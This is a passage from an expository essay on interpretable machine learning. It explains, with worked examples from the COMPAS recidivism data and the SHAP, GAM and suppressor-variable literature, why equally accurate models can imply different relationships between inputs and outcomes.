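# Why accurate models can misdescribe their data, and what this means for choosing models by accuracy

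## What does it mean for an accurate model to misdescribe its data?

A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into an estimate of an outcome. Courts, lenders and hospitals use such models. Many of the people who fit them also want to know how the outcome depends on the inputs, such as whether risk rises with age, or whether race still makes a difference once the model takes criminal record into account. They usually choose the model that forecasts best and infer these relationships from it. But several models can forecast equally well and imply quite different relationships.

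One example comes from Broward County, Florida, where the authorities score defendants with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to county criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the resulting file of 6,172 defendants, 2,809 of whom had a new arrest within two years. Researchers have used the file to test models ever since. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted models to it with nine algorithms, using six inputs that included race, sex and length of stay in jail.

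They scored each model on a held-out test set, a random 15 percent of the cases, which they had not used for fitting. A flexible model can memorise the cases it was fitted to, so its score on those is weak evidence of its predictive accuracy, which means how well it does on unseen cases. The main score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with a new arrest above a random person without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Six of the nine algorithms scored between 0.742 and 0.745.

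### Same score, different curves

All nine algorithms produce generalized additive models, or GAMs, which add up one separate curve per input:

$$g(E[y]) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is its probability $p$; $f_0$ is a constant; and each $f_j$ is a shape function, the curve the model has learned for input $x_j$. The function $g$ keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes it is the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose the constant is −0.2, a defendant's age adds 0.5, the number of prior arrests adds 0.4, and every other curve is zero. The sum is 0.7, which gives a 67 percent probability of re-arrest. If the race curve then adds 0.3, the probability rises to 73 percent. An input with a flat curve does not affect the prediction.

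Chang and colleagues plotted these curves side by side. The race curve is almost flat in EBM-BF, but Spline and FLAM show a clear race effect, and Spline's is strong. For length of stay, FLAM's curve is flat and Spline's climbs steeply. The AUCs were 0.745 for EBM-BF, 0.743 for Spline and 0.742 for FLAM, and their standard deviation across random splits of the data was at least 0.015, several times the gaps between the models. A user who chose the model with the highest AUC would have chosen EBM-BF and concluded that race hardly matters once the other inputs are known.

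A different score does not help much. The AUC looks only at ranking, whereas log loss penalises predicted probabilities for being far from what happened. For one case it is

$$-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

with $y$ equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 percent costs 0.11 if the arrest happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. Giving everyone in the file the average rate of 45.5 percent would cost 0.689 per person. EBM-BF scored 0.589. Its close relative EBM (explainable boosting machine) scored 0.586, half a percent better, and has a much larger race effect.

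EBM and EBM-BF both build their curves from many small decision trees, but they differ in how they choose which input to use next. EBM cycles through the inputs, so each one is used to reduce the remaining error, while EBM-BF always chooses the input that reduces the error most. Where race is correlated with stronger inputs, EBM-BF can capture the same information through those inputs and barely use race. This preference is an example of inductive bias, which is a learning algorithm's tendency to favour certain patterns when the data don't determine which to choose. EBM-BF favours few inputs. Spline favours smooth curves, and FLAM, which penalises every jump between neighbouring values, favours flat stretches.

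The Rashomon set contains all the near-equals in a class of models, meaning those that score within a stated tolerance of the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman named the underlying effect. With log loss $L$, best model $f^*$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, a model $f$ belongs to the set if $L(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)L(f^*)$. The tolerance is a choice, and Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, allowed 15 percent above the lowest squared error. EBM and EBM-BF would count as near-equals under a tolerance thirty times stricter.

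### Explanation, model, data and world

Three separate links connect a plotted curve to a fact about crime in Florida, and people arguing about explainable models often treat them as one.

- Explanation faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model itself computes, whatever the data are like.
- Data fidelity is how closely the patterns a model has learned match the true patterns in the population its data come from.
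- The link from data to world covers two things: whether the records represent the people and events of interest, and whether a pattern in them reflects a cause.

Any of these can break while the others hold.

Faithfulness is mostly a problem for models too complicated to read directly, where the user relies on a summary. A common summary is the partial dependence plot. For age, it shows the model's average prediction when every case in the data has its age set to 25, then 26, and so on. Averaging can hide an input's effect. Suppose the outcome is exactly $x_1 x_2$, with both inputs independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a model has learned this perfectly. The partial dependence plot for $x_1$ is a flat line at zero, because positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel, so a reader of the plot would think that $x_1$ has no effect.

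Other summaries attach a number to each input. Feature importance measures how much a model relies on an input. One way to compute it is to shuffle that input's values among the test cases and measure how much worse the predictions get. SHAP values divide the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Averaging an input's absolute SHAP values over many cases gives another measure of importance. LIME, an alternative to SHAP, fits a simple linear model to the model's predictions around one case.

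Spieker and colleagues checked SHAP and LIME explanations against the models they were supposed to explain. Slightly changing the input that an explanation ranks highest should move the prediction more than slightly changing the one it ranks lowest. On California house prices, the check failed for 6 percent of test cases with either method. On wine quality, where the eleven chemical inputs are correlated, it failed for 26 percent with SHAP and 20 percent with LIME. This is only one way to probe a model, and the researchers treat a failed check as a reason to look closer, not as proof that the explanation is wrong. All the models tested were close to the best available in accuracy, but this did not guarantee that explanations of them were faithful.

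Data fidelity can fail even when an explanation describes the model correctly. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated an extreme case with twenty inputs of pure noise and a target unrelated to any of them. A boosted-tree model overfitted the small sample and relied on several of the inputs. SHAP importance correctly showed that reliance, while shuffling the inputs in fresh test data correctly showed that none of them helped prediction. A user who took the SHAP ranking as a finding about the data would have inferred relationships that did not exist. Testing on unseen cases reveals the problem in this simulation, but test scores do not reveal it in the COMPAS file.

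Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, tie the "true pattern" in data to the best possible predictor, which depends on the score. Under squared error, the best predictor is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, $E[Y \mid X]$. Under a score equivalent to log loss, it is the full set of outcome probabilities, $P(Y \mid X)$. A question about the data is then a question about some property of that ideal predictor, and the user answers it by computing the same property from the fitted model. They call the distance between the ideal predictor's property and the fitted model's property model error, and it directly measures lost fidelity. They distinguish it from estimation error, which arises because the user computes the property from a limited number of cases.

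In their running example, Freiesleben and colleagues predict the mathematics grades of Portuguese school students. A neural network using all the available inputs had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese-language grade alone. They then used the network to plot the expected mathematics grade against the language grade. The uncertainty band was narrow for language grades from 8 to 17 (out of 20). Outside that range, where there were few students, the true value could lie far from the curve, and most of the uncertainty came from model error. So fidelity can be good over one part of a curve and poor over another, even though the model has a single overall score. The bands also assume that the learning algorithm gets the pattern right on average over many samples, and the researchers admit that nobody can test this. An algorithm with a strong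 inductive bias in the wrong direction would violate the assumption.

The COMPAS file most visibly breaks the link from data to world. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in a closely related ProPublica file of 7,214 people. The reporters kept anyone they could follow for two years, and also anyone with a new arrest within two years, however recent the screening. Among defendants screened after 1 April 2014, this rule removed those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. The error raised the file's re-arrest rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The 6,172-person file has a rate of 45.5 percent, which suggests that it has the same error.

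A model could reproduce such a file perfectly and still overstate the average risk by about nine percentage points, and the AUC would not reveal the error. Barenstein plotted the curves from which the AUC of the COMPAS score is calculated, before and after the correction, and the curves coincided. The AUC compares people who had a new arrest with people who did not, so the number in each group does not affect it, provided the surplus cases have similar scores to the rest. The scores were similar here, with 62 percent of the surplus cases and 63 percent of the others having medium or high scores.

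A deeper problem is that the file records arrests, not offences. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that the resulting measurement error is correlated with race because policing differs from place to place. Restricting the outcome to violent crime does not solve this, since *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) raises the same objection to COMPAS itself. So even if Spline's race curve were exactly right about re-arrest in Broward County, it would not follow that the groups differ by that much in how often they reoffend.

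Even a correct curve would not show what causes what. Freiesleben and colleagues state that models of this kind reveal only associations unless the user adds further assumptions. Spline's rising curve for length of stay could mean that courts hold riskier people longer, that detention itself makes a later arrest more likely, or both. The curve would look the same in each case. Barenstein cites evidence from other work on COMPAS that detention does have this effect.

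### "True to the model or true to the data"

The phrase "true to the model or true to the data" sounds like the distinction between faithfulness and fidelity, but it has a narrower meaning. It comes from a dispute about SHAP. To work out an input's share of a prediction, SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the expected prediction when that input is revealed. The method therefore needs an expected prediction when only some inputs are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The interventional way draws the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. The observational way draws them from cases with similar values for the known inputs, which preserves the correlations among the inputs.

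Interventional and observational values are the same when the inputs are independent but can differ sharply when they are not. For example, a model with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, might output $3x_2$, where the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. When both inputs equal 1, the interventional values are 0 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, while the observational values are $1.5\rho$ and $3 - 1.5\rho$. At a correlation of 0.8, the observational values are 1.2 and 1.8, so $x_1$ gets two fifths of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

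In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey records of 25,535 Americans, leaving out body mass index. When assigning credit to inputs, the interventional method gave body mass index none, while the observational method gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference. They argue that neither answer is a mistake and that the choice of method depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change this lender's model. In their test on peer-to-peer loan data, resetting the inputs that the interventional method ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than resetting those the observational method ranked highest. A biologist looking for genes that influence drug response cares little about one particular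 model, and would rather see credit spread over all the genes that carry information about the response.

For that second purpose, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and generated the drug response themselves, as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000 plus noise. The true pattern in this semi-synthetic data is known because the outcomes come from a known formula. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

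*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses this vocabulary, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of value. But "true to the data" overstates what observational SHAP values describe. As *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) puts it, "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world." Observational SHAP values take the correlations among the inputs from the data, but they take the link between inputs and outcome from the fitted model. If the model has that link wrong, the values will be wrong too.

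Another result from the gene experiment bears more directly on fidelity. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated inputs, and kept the interventional method for both. The Elastic Net's ranking recovered more of the true genes. Since the explanation method stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the model. (The comparison does not hold predictive accuracy equal, so it demonstrates a difference in fidelity and not yet a difference in fidelity at the same score.)

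Additive models make this kind of reasoning much easier, which is why the COMPAS disagreement is so useful. In a GAM the shape functions are the model. Partial dependence computed on the log-odds scale returns each shape function, shifted by a constant, because the average of the other curves does not depend on that input's value. The curves therefore show exactly what the model computes, so when two GAMs fitted to the same file have clearly different race curves, the explanation method cannot have caused the difference. Flaws in the file cannot have caused it either, because they are the same for both models. For a given set of inputs, the population has only one best set of additive curves, unless some inputs exactly duplicate others. At least one of the two models must therefore misdescribe the population its data come from.

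### The exact claim

A model can score at or near the best anyone has achieved on unseen cases without having learned patterns close to the true ones. An exception would be a model that reached the lowest log loss theoretically possible, because its probabilities would equal $P(Y \mid X)$ wherever cases occur. Real models usually stop short of that minimum, and, as Molnar and colleagues point out, in most practical situations nobody knows where it lies. Users can therefore see which model scores best, but not how far even that model is from the minimum.

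The claim that accuracy does not guarantee fidelity is much weaker than the claim that accuracy is uninformative. One pair of equally accurate models with contradictory curves is enough to prove the weaker claim, and the COMPAS data provide several. Proving the stronger claim would require evidence that more accurate models are generally no closer to the truth. A small simulation by Molnar and colleagues suggests the opposite. They fitted a linear model, a random forest and a support vector machine (a method that can fit smooth, curved relationships) to data from a known formula. The linear model was too rigid and the forest overfitted. The support vector machine had low error on unseen cases, and its partial dependence curves came closest to the true ones.

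## How can two models score the same and describe different patterns?

Under squared error, a model's score depends on how far its predictions lie from those of the best possible predictor. Call that predictor $f^*(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, and let $f$ be any other model. For each case,

$$(Y-f)^2 = (Y-f^*)^2 + (f-f^*)^2 + 2(Y-f^*)(f^*-f)$$

Among cases with the same inputs, $f^*-f$ is a constant and $Y-f^*$ averages zero, so the last term vanishes on average. Write $R(f)$ for the average squared error of $f$ over the population. Then

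$$R(f) - R(f^*) = E\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]$$

The left side is the model's excess error, and the right side is the average squared distance between its predictions and the best predictions, those of $f^*$, over the population. A model with almost no excess error must therefore make nearly the same predictions as $f^*$ in most cases, so two such models must nearly agree.

A small excess error still leaves room for noticeable differences in predictions, because the excess is the square of the distance from the best possible predictions. If the noise has variance 1, an excess of 0.01 is only about 1% of the total error, but it allows a root-mean-square distance of 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Two models that each have this excess can differ from each other by up to 0.2. The limit is this tight only when both scores are close to the best possible. Two models with the same score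 could each have an excess of 0.25, and their predictions could then differ by as much as 1.

Log loss works in a similar way. If $p^*$ is the true probability and $p$ the predicted one, the excess is the average of

$$p^*\log\frac{p^*}{p} + (1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-p}$$

which is never less than $2(p-p^*)^2$. In the COMPAS file, the log losses of EBM and EBM-BF differed by 0.003. Suppose EBM were the best possible predictor and that gap were exact. EBM-BF's probabilities could then be off by about 4 percentage points in root-mean-square terms. That is enough room for them to be 4 points too high for one half of the defendants and 4 points too low for the other half.

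A good score limits how wrong a model's predictions can be, on average, where there are data. Users who want to know how an outcome depends on its inputs look at the model's coefficients and curves, and often at small groups of cases, where a good score limits errors much less.

### Correlated inputs

In an invented example, the outcome is $y = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 and the two inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Both inputs matter equally, and the best possible predictor has an average squared error of 1.000.

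A model that uses only $x_1$ is almost as accurate as one that uses both variables. Among cases with a given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is $0.99x_1$, so the best such model predicts $0.5x_1 + 0.495x_1 = 0.995x_1$. It leaves out only $0.5(x_2 - 0.99x_1)$, which has a variance of $0.25 \times (1-0.99^2) = 0.004975$, so its error is 1.005. By symmetry, a model that uses only $x_2$ has the same error. One model describes the outcome as depending only on $x_1$ and the other only on $x_2$, but no test set, however large, would show either to be more accurate.

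Many other combinations score nearly as well. For a model $ax_1 + bx_2$, the excess error is $(a-0.5)^2 + (b-0.5)^2 + 1.98(a-0.5)(b-0.5)$, which gives:

| Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.005 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.005 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.020 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.995 |

The score depends heavily on the sum of the two coefficients but barely on how the model divides that sum between them. In the fourth row, $x_2$ appears to lower the outcome, yet the error is only 2 percent above the minimum.

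A large enough test set would separate the $x_1$-only model from the best predictor. The efficient way is a paired comparison, which scores both models on the same cases and averages the differences. Write $r = 0.5(x_2-0.99x_1)$ for the part that the $x_1$-only model misses. On each case the difference in squared error is

$$(\varepsilon + r)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 2\varepsilon r + r^2$$

The difference per case has a mean of 0.004975 and a variance of $4 \times 0.004975 + 2 \times 0.004975^2$, or about 0.01995, so its standard deviation is 0.141. Over $n$ cases, the average difference has a standard error of $0.141/\sqrt{n}$, and the mean equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 3,200 (3,100 with the conventional multiplier of 1.96). Even with that many cases, the observed difference would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. A test set made from 15 percent of the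 COMPAS file has about 930 people. Comparing scores from two separate test sets would take about 650,000 cases in each, because the noise no longer cancels.

The two models disagree sharply about some cases that hardly ever occur. For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, the best predictor gives 0 and the $x_1$-only model gives 1.99. With a correlation of 0.99, a gap of 4 between the inputs is 28 standard deviations from the average gap. The disagreement matters to someone who plans to act on the model, because a programme that raised $x_1$ and left $x_2$ alone would create such cases.

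In additive models, the same ambiguity affects whole curves. Statisticians call it concurvity, and Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of curves, not all zero, that add up to a constant across the data. A user can add any multiple of these curves to a fitted model without changing its predictions. This can happen even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In one of their examples, $x_1$ is normally distributed, $x_2$ is its absolute value and the outcome equals $x_2$. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero, yet a model can fit the outcome perfectly with a straight line in $x_2$, a V-shaped curve in $x_1$, or any mixture of the two. They fitted a neural additive model, in which a small neural network learns each curve, and the contributions from the two inputs had a correlation of 0.92. Adding a penalty on correlated contributions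 reduced the correlation to −0.03, with little loss of accuracy.

In another of their examples, a model splits a time series into a daily and a weekly cycle. When each cycle could contain many frequencies, the model fitted the series closely, but the two components contained high-frequency waves that cancelled each other. The correlation between the components was −0.64. A user who plotted the daily cycle would have seen oscillations that the series does not have. With the penalty, the waves disappeared and the fit was about as close.

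The result was less tidy on real data. Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models on California house prices from 60 random starting points. In the models without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, and the importance of strongly correlated inputs varied considerably between starts. The penalty made both curves nearly flat and the importances more consistent, but it raised the typical prediction error by about 10 percent, from roughly $58,000 to $64,000. With that difference in error, the penalised and unpenalised models are no longer similarly accurate, so some of what the penalty removed was probably real. The variation across starting points is better evidence of ambiguity, because the data and the algorithm were the same each time.

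### Narrow and rare patterns

An error in a small part of the population costs little on average. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have a true risk of 5 percent and a model predicts 20 percent for them. The cost in squared error is the group's share times the squared mistake:

$$0.01 \times 0.15^2 = 0.000225$$

Being off by 1.5 percentage points for every patient would add as much to the model's squared error. Selecting models by squared error alone therefore counts these two faults as equal, although the model overstates the small group's risk fourfold.

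Suppose all other patients have a true risk of 20 percent and the model is right about them. The best possible squared error is then 0.1589, and the model's is 0.1591. Log loss penalizes the model's error somewhat more, but the excess is still only about 0.0009 on a minimum of 0.497, or 0.2 percent.

By the same calculation as before, a paired comparison would need about 3,800 test patients to detect the mistake at two standard errors. Only 38 of them would belong to the small group. The model would predict between seven and eight events among those 38, and about two would occur. Someone who knew to look at that group would get the same evidence from those 38 patients alone.

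A narrow spike or dip in a shape function also affects few cases, so an algorithm can leave it out with little loss of accuracy, and one that favors smooth curves, like Spline, will tend to round it off. Some of these spikes and dips come from how people recorded the data. In the MIMIC-II intensive-care records, for example, risk dips at one value of an oxygen measurement where analysts had filled in missing readings. Where there are no cases at all, errors in the curve don't affect measured accuracy. The Portuguese school example had a milder form of this problem at very low and very high language grades.

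Whether a rare pattern matters depends on the question. A lender forecasting total losses can ignore a pattern found only in a group that makes up 1 percent of borrowers, but that pattern matters to a borrower in the group.

### A wrong model that predicts better

With correlated inputs and rare patterns, a predictor that matches the true pattern exactly still scores best, even if only slightly. But users only have models fitted to limited samples, and among these, a model that leaves out a real effect can predict better than one with the right inputs.

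Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains this with a standard decomposition. If $\hat f$ is the fitted model, its expected squared error on a new case with inputs $x$ is

$$E[(Y-\hat f(x))^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

The first term is the noise in the outcome, which remains even for a perfect model. The second comes from bias, the gap between the true value and what the algorithm would predict on average over many samples. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. The second and third terms together are the excess error, averaged over possible samples. A researcher who wants to represent the underlying relationship tries to make the bias small. A forecaster cares only about the sum, and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more.

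Shmueli's own case is a linear relationship with two inputs. The correct model estimates both coefficients and has no bias. The "wrong" model drops the second input, which introduces bias but leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate. She gives a general condition, due to Wu, Harris and McAuley, under which leaving out $q$ inputs lowers the expected error:

$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2^\top X_2^\top (I-H_1)X_2\beta_2$$

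Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $X_2$ holds the omitted inputs' values in the training data, and $\beta_2$ holds their true coefficients. Multiplying by $I-H_1$ removes whatever the remaining inputs can reproduce. So the right side measures how much the omitted inputs contribute that nothing else can supply. When there is one omitted input with variance 1, and it has correlation $\rho$ with the one that stays, the condition is approximately

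$$\sigma^2 > n\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$$

Suppose the omitted input is independent of the other one and has a true coefficient of 0.05, and the noise variance is 1. Leaving the input out adds a squared bias of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Estimating its coefficient from $n$ cases adds a variance of about $1/n$, which is 0.005 at $n = 200$, so the model without the real effect predicts better on average. The two models predict equally well at 400 cases. At 4,000 cases the variance is only 0.00025, a tenth of the squared bias, and the correct model predicts better.

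When inputs are highly correlated, leaving out a much larger effect can still improve prediction. In the example with two inputs correlated at 0.99, $x_2$ has a coefficient of 0.5, ten times as large. But $0.5^2 \times (1-0.99^2)$ is only 0.004975, so with fewer than about 200 training cases the model that drops $x_2$ has the lower expected error. Shmueli lists high correlation among the conditions that favour the wrong model, along with noisy data, small omitted effects, small samples and omitted inputs that vary little. She also quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's warning that concluding a model is "truer" because it predicts better "is not a valid inference."

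The excess-error identity still holds for these models, so if the smaller model predicts better, its predictions are closer to $f^*$ on average, even though it omits an input that has an effect. Its coefficient is also typically closer in the example where the true value is 0.05. The smaller model always sets the coefficient to 0, so it is wrong by 0.05. The larger model's estimate has a standard error of 0.071 at 200 cases, so it typically misses by more, and it has the wrong sign 24 percent of the time. The user's mistake is to conclude that an input has no effect because the better-scoring model omits it. The larger model at least comes with a standard error, from which the user could see that 200 cases are too few to settle the matter.

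Shmueli's main interest is in causal theories, but this arithmetic also applies to associations. Many algorithms deliberately accept some bias to reduce variance. The Lasso sets small coefficients to zero, and smoothing penalties flatten curves, because this often improves predictions. When someone tunes such a penalty for the best score, the resulting zero coefficients and flat stretches partly reflect the size of the sample.

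### Scores that ignore part of the prediction

Squared error and log loss penalise any departure from the true probabilities, but a model can achieve an optimal AUC or accuracy rate even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, work out what a model loses when it ranks cases in the wrong order. Expressed in terms of the AUC, the shortfall of a model $s$ from the best possible value is

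$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}\,E\big[\,|\eta(X)-\eta(X')| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s \text{ ranks } X \text{ and } X' \text{ in the wrong order}\}\,\big]$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two random cases, $\eta$ is the true probability of the event and $p$ is its overall rate. A pair in the right order adds nothing to the shortfall, however wrong the two predicted probabilities are. Clémençon and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation of an optimal ranking score is therefore also optimal. If the true risks of three people are 10, 20 and 30 percent, a model that predicts 1, 50 and 99 percent ranks them perfectly.

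For a GAM, this means someone could halve every shape function without changing the AUC. If a given number of prior arrests really adds 0.4 to the log odds of re-arrest, the halved model would add only 0.2. The same limit applies to the ROC curve, the plot from which analysts calculate the AUC. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes that a distance between two models' ROC curves compares how the models order cases, not their scoring functions.

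The weight $|\eta(X)-\eta(X')|$ in the formula is more relevant to the COMPAS disagreement than rescaling all the curves together, which cannot turn a clear race effect into a flat line. Ordering a pair wrongly lowers AUC only slightly if the two people's true risks are close, and dropping a modest effect mostly reorders such pairs. In an invented population, all inputs but one spread people's risk evenly between 10 and 90 percent. The remaining yes-or-no input, independent of the others, raises the risk by 5 points for half the people and lowers it by 5 points for the other half. The best possible AUC is 0.773. A model that ignores the yes-or-no input misses a 10-point difference between the two groups but still has an AUC of 0.767. The loss of 0.006 is less than half the standard deviation that Chang and colleagues found across random splits of the COMPAS file.

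A good log loss gives some protection against a poor ranking. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) sets out to bound how far a model's ranking falls short of the best possible by how far its loss exceeds the minimum, for a family of probability scores. A good ranking doesn't protect the probabilities in the same way, since the example of the three people shows that a model can rank perfectly and still give very poor probabilities.

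The accuracy rate discards even more. It converts each prediction to a yes or no, usually by asking whether the probability is above one half, and counts the correct answers. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule with the fewest possible errors, which is to predict the event wherever its true probability exceeds one half. How far the probability is from one half doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 2 percent risk of dying and the other half have an 18 percent risk. A model that predicts survival for everyone, without using any inputs, has an accuracy rate of 90 percent. No model with this information can do better, because no patient's risk exceeds one half. A second model that gave both groups their exact risks would have the same accuracy rate, even though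 it would describe a ninefold difference in risk that the first model leaves out.

### Suppressor variables

A user could misread even the best possible predictor, because it may give a large weight to an input that has no association with the outcome. Such an input, called a suppressor variable, helps by removing noise from another input.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, so $x_1 = s + d$. A second sensor picks up only the heartbeat, so $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The two sensors have weights of the same size, 1 and −1, but the second picks up none of the signal. The researchers point out that a surgeon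 who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

The suppressor can have the larger weight. In their next example, the model has to separate two classes that have different averages on $x_1$, 1.5 and −1.5, and the same average on $x_2$. The noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The best classifier uses $x_1 + 2x_2$, so the uninformative input gets twice the weight. Adding $2x_2$ reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 for $x_1$ alone to 0.92. These values imply an accuracy of about 93 percent without the suppressor and 99 percent with it, so selecting models by score would favor including it.

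Wilming and colleagues derive the general formula for this kind of problem. If the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best classifier's weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor has zero weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. Its weight can be arbitrarily large if $s_2$ is small compared with $s_1$, because the model must then scale $x_2$ up to cancel the noise in $x_1$. The weight is small if the noise correlation is weak and the inputs are on similar scales.

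A suppressor's weight correctly describes a pattern in the data, but the pattern is conditional. Among recordings with the same $x_1$, a higher heartbeat reading implies a weaker signal. Across all recordings, the heartbeat reading and the signal are unrelated. The model has learned nothing false, but a user who reads the weight as the overall association misinterprets it.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, offer a medical version. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model then needs age to judge whether a given reading is high. With invented numbers, suppose normal pressure is $100 + 0.5 \times \text{age}$ and each unit above it adds 0.04 to the log odds of disease. Written out in terms of the two inputs, and leaving aside the constant, the log odds are

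$$0.04 \times \text{pressure} - 0.02 \times \text{age}$$

The model gives a 70-year-old log odds 0.8 lower than a 30-year-old with the same reading, as if age protected against the disease, even though the disease is equally common at all ages. Another analyst might convert each reading to its distance from the norm for the patient's age and fit a model to that single input. The two models would make identical predictions for every patient and so score the same on any measure, but only the first would include a negative effect of age.

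Common checks do not reveal a suppressor. In the pure-noise simulation by Molnar and colleagues, shuffling inputs in fresh data exposed the useless ones, but shuffling a suppressor makes predictions worse because the model uses it to cancel noise. Wilming and colleagues calculate that both shuffling-based importance and partial dependence plots assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. Removing the suppressor also hurts performance, so an explanation that ranks it highly will pass a faithfulness test.

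Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models that replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example where the suppressor had twice the weight, the correction gives zero for the suppressor and a positive value for $x_1$. Brain researchers use this method. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because a linear model can give weight to sources that carry no relevant signal and only cancel correlated noise.

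The correction depends on a particular definition of importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that an input should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the outcome. This definition suits a scientist looking for the brain region that carries a signal, but not an engineer who wants to know which sensors the model would perform worse without. Another drawback is that it excludes inputs that predict the outcome only in combination. Suppose an outcome occurs whenever exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, so neither could count as important, although together they determine it.

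GAMs are easy to read but have the same difficulty. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the covariance correction to shape functions and applies it to COMPAS and to MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Clark and colleagues found that a GAM predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV used one input that was uninformative about mortality by itself. The model used another input, which was somewhat informative, in the opposite direction, and it made almost no use of a third that predicted death on its own.

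Suppression also makes the race curves in COMPAS harder to interpret. Haufe and colleagues (2024) observe that a model may give weight to a protected attribute such as race only to remove variation related to it from other inputs. For example, if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a given number of prior arrests would not mean the same thing in both groups, and a model could use race to adjust for that. A race curve that isn't flat could then accurately describe the conditional pattern and still differ, in size or even direction, from the gap in re-arrest rates between the groups.

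## What did the 2021 study of additive models measure and find?

Chang and colleagues wanted to know which GAM a user should believe when several predict equally well but contradict each other, as the COMPAS race curves do. They scored each algorithm on predictive accuracy, how many inputs its models rely on, and how closely the models match the true patterns (fidelity). Because nobody knows the true curves behind real data, they estimated fidelity indirectly on real data and measured it directly on semi-synthetic data whose curves they had set.

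### Algorithms, datasets and accuracy

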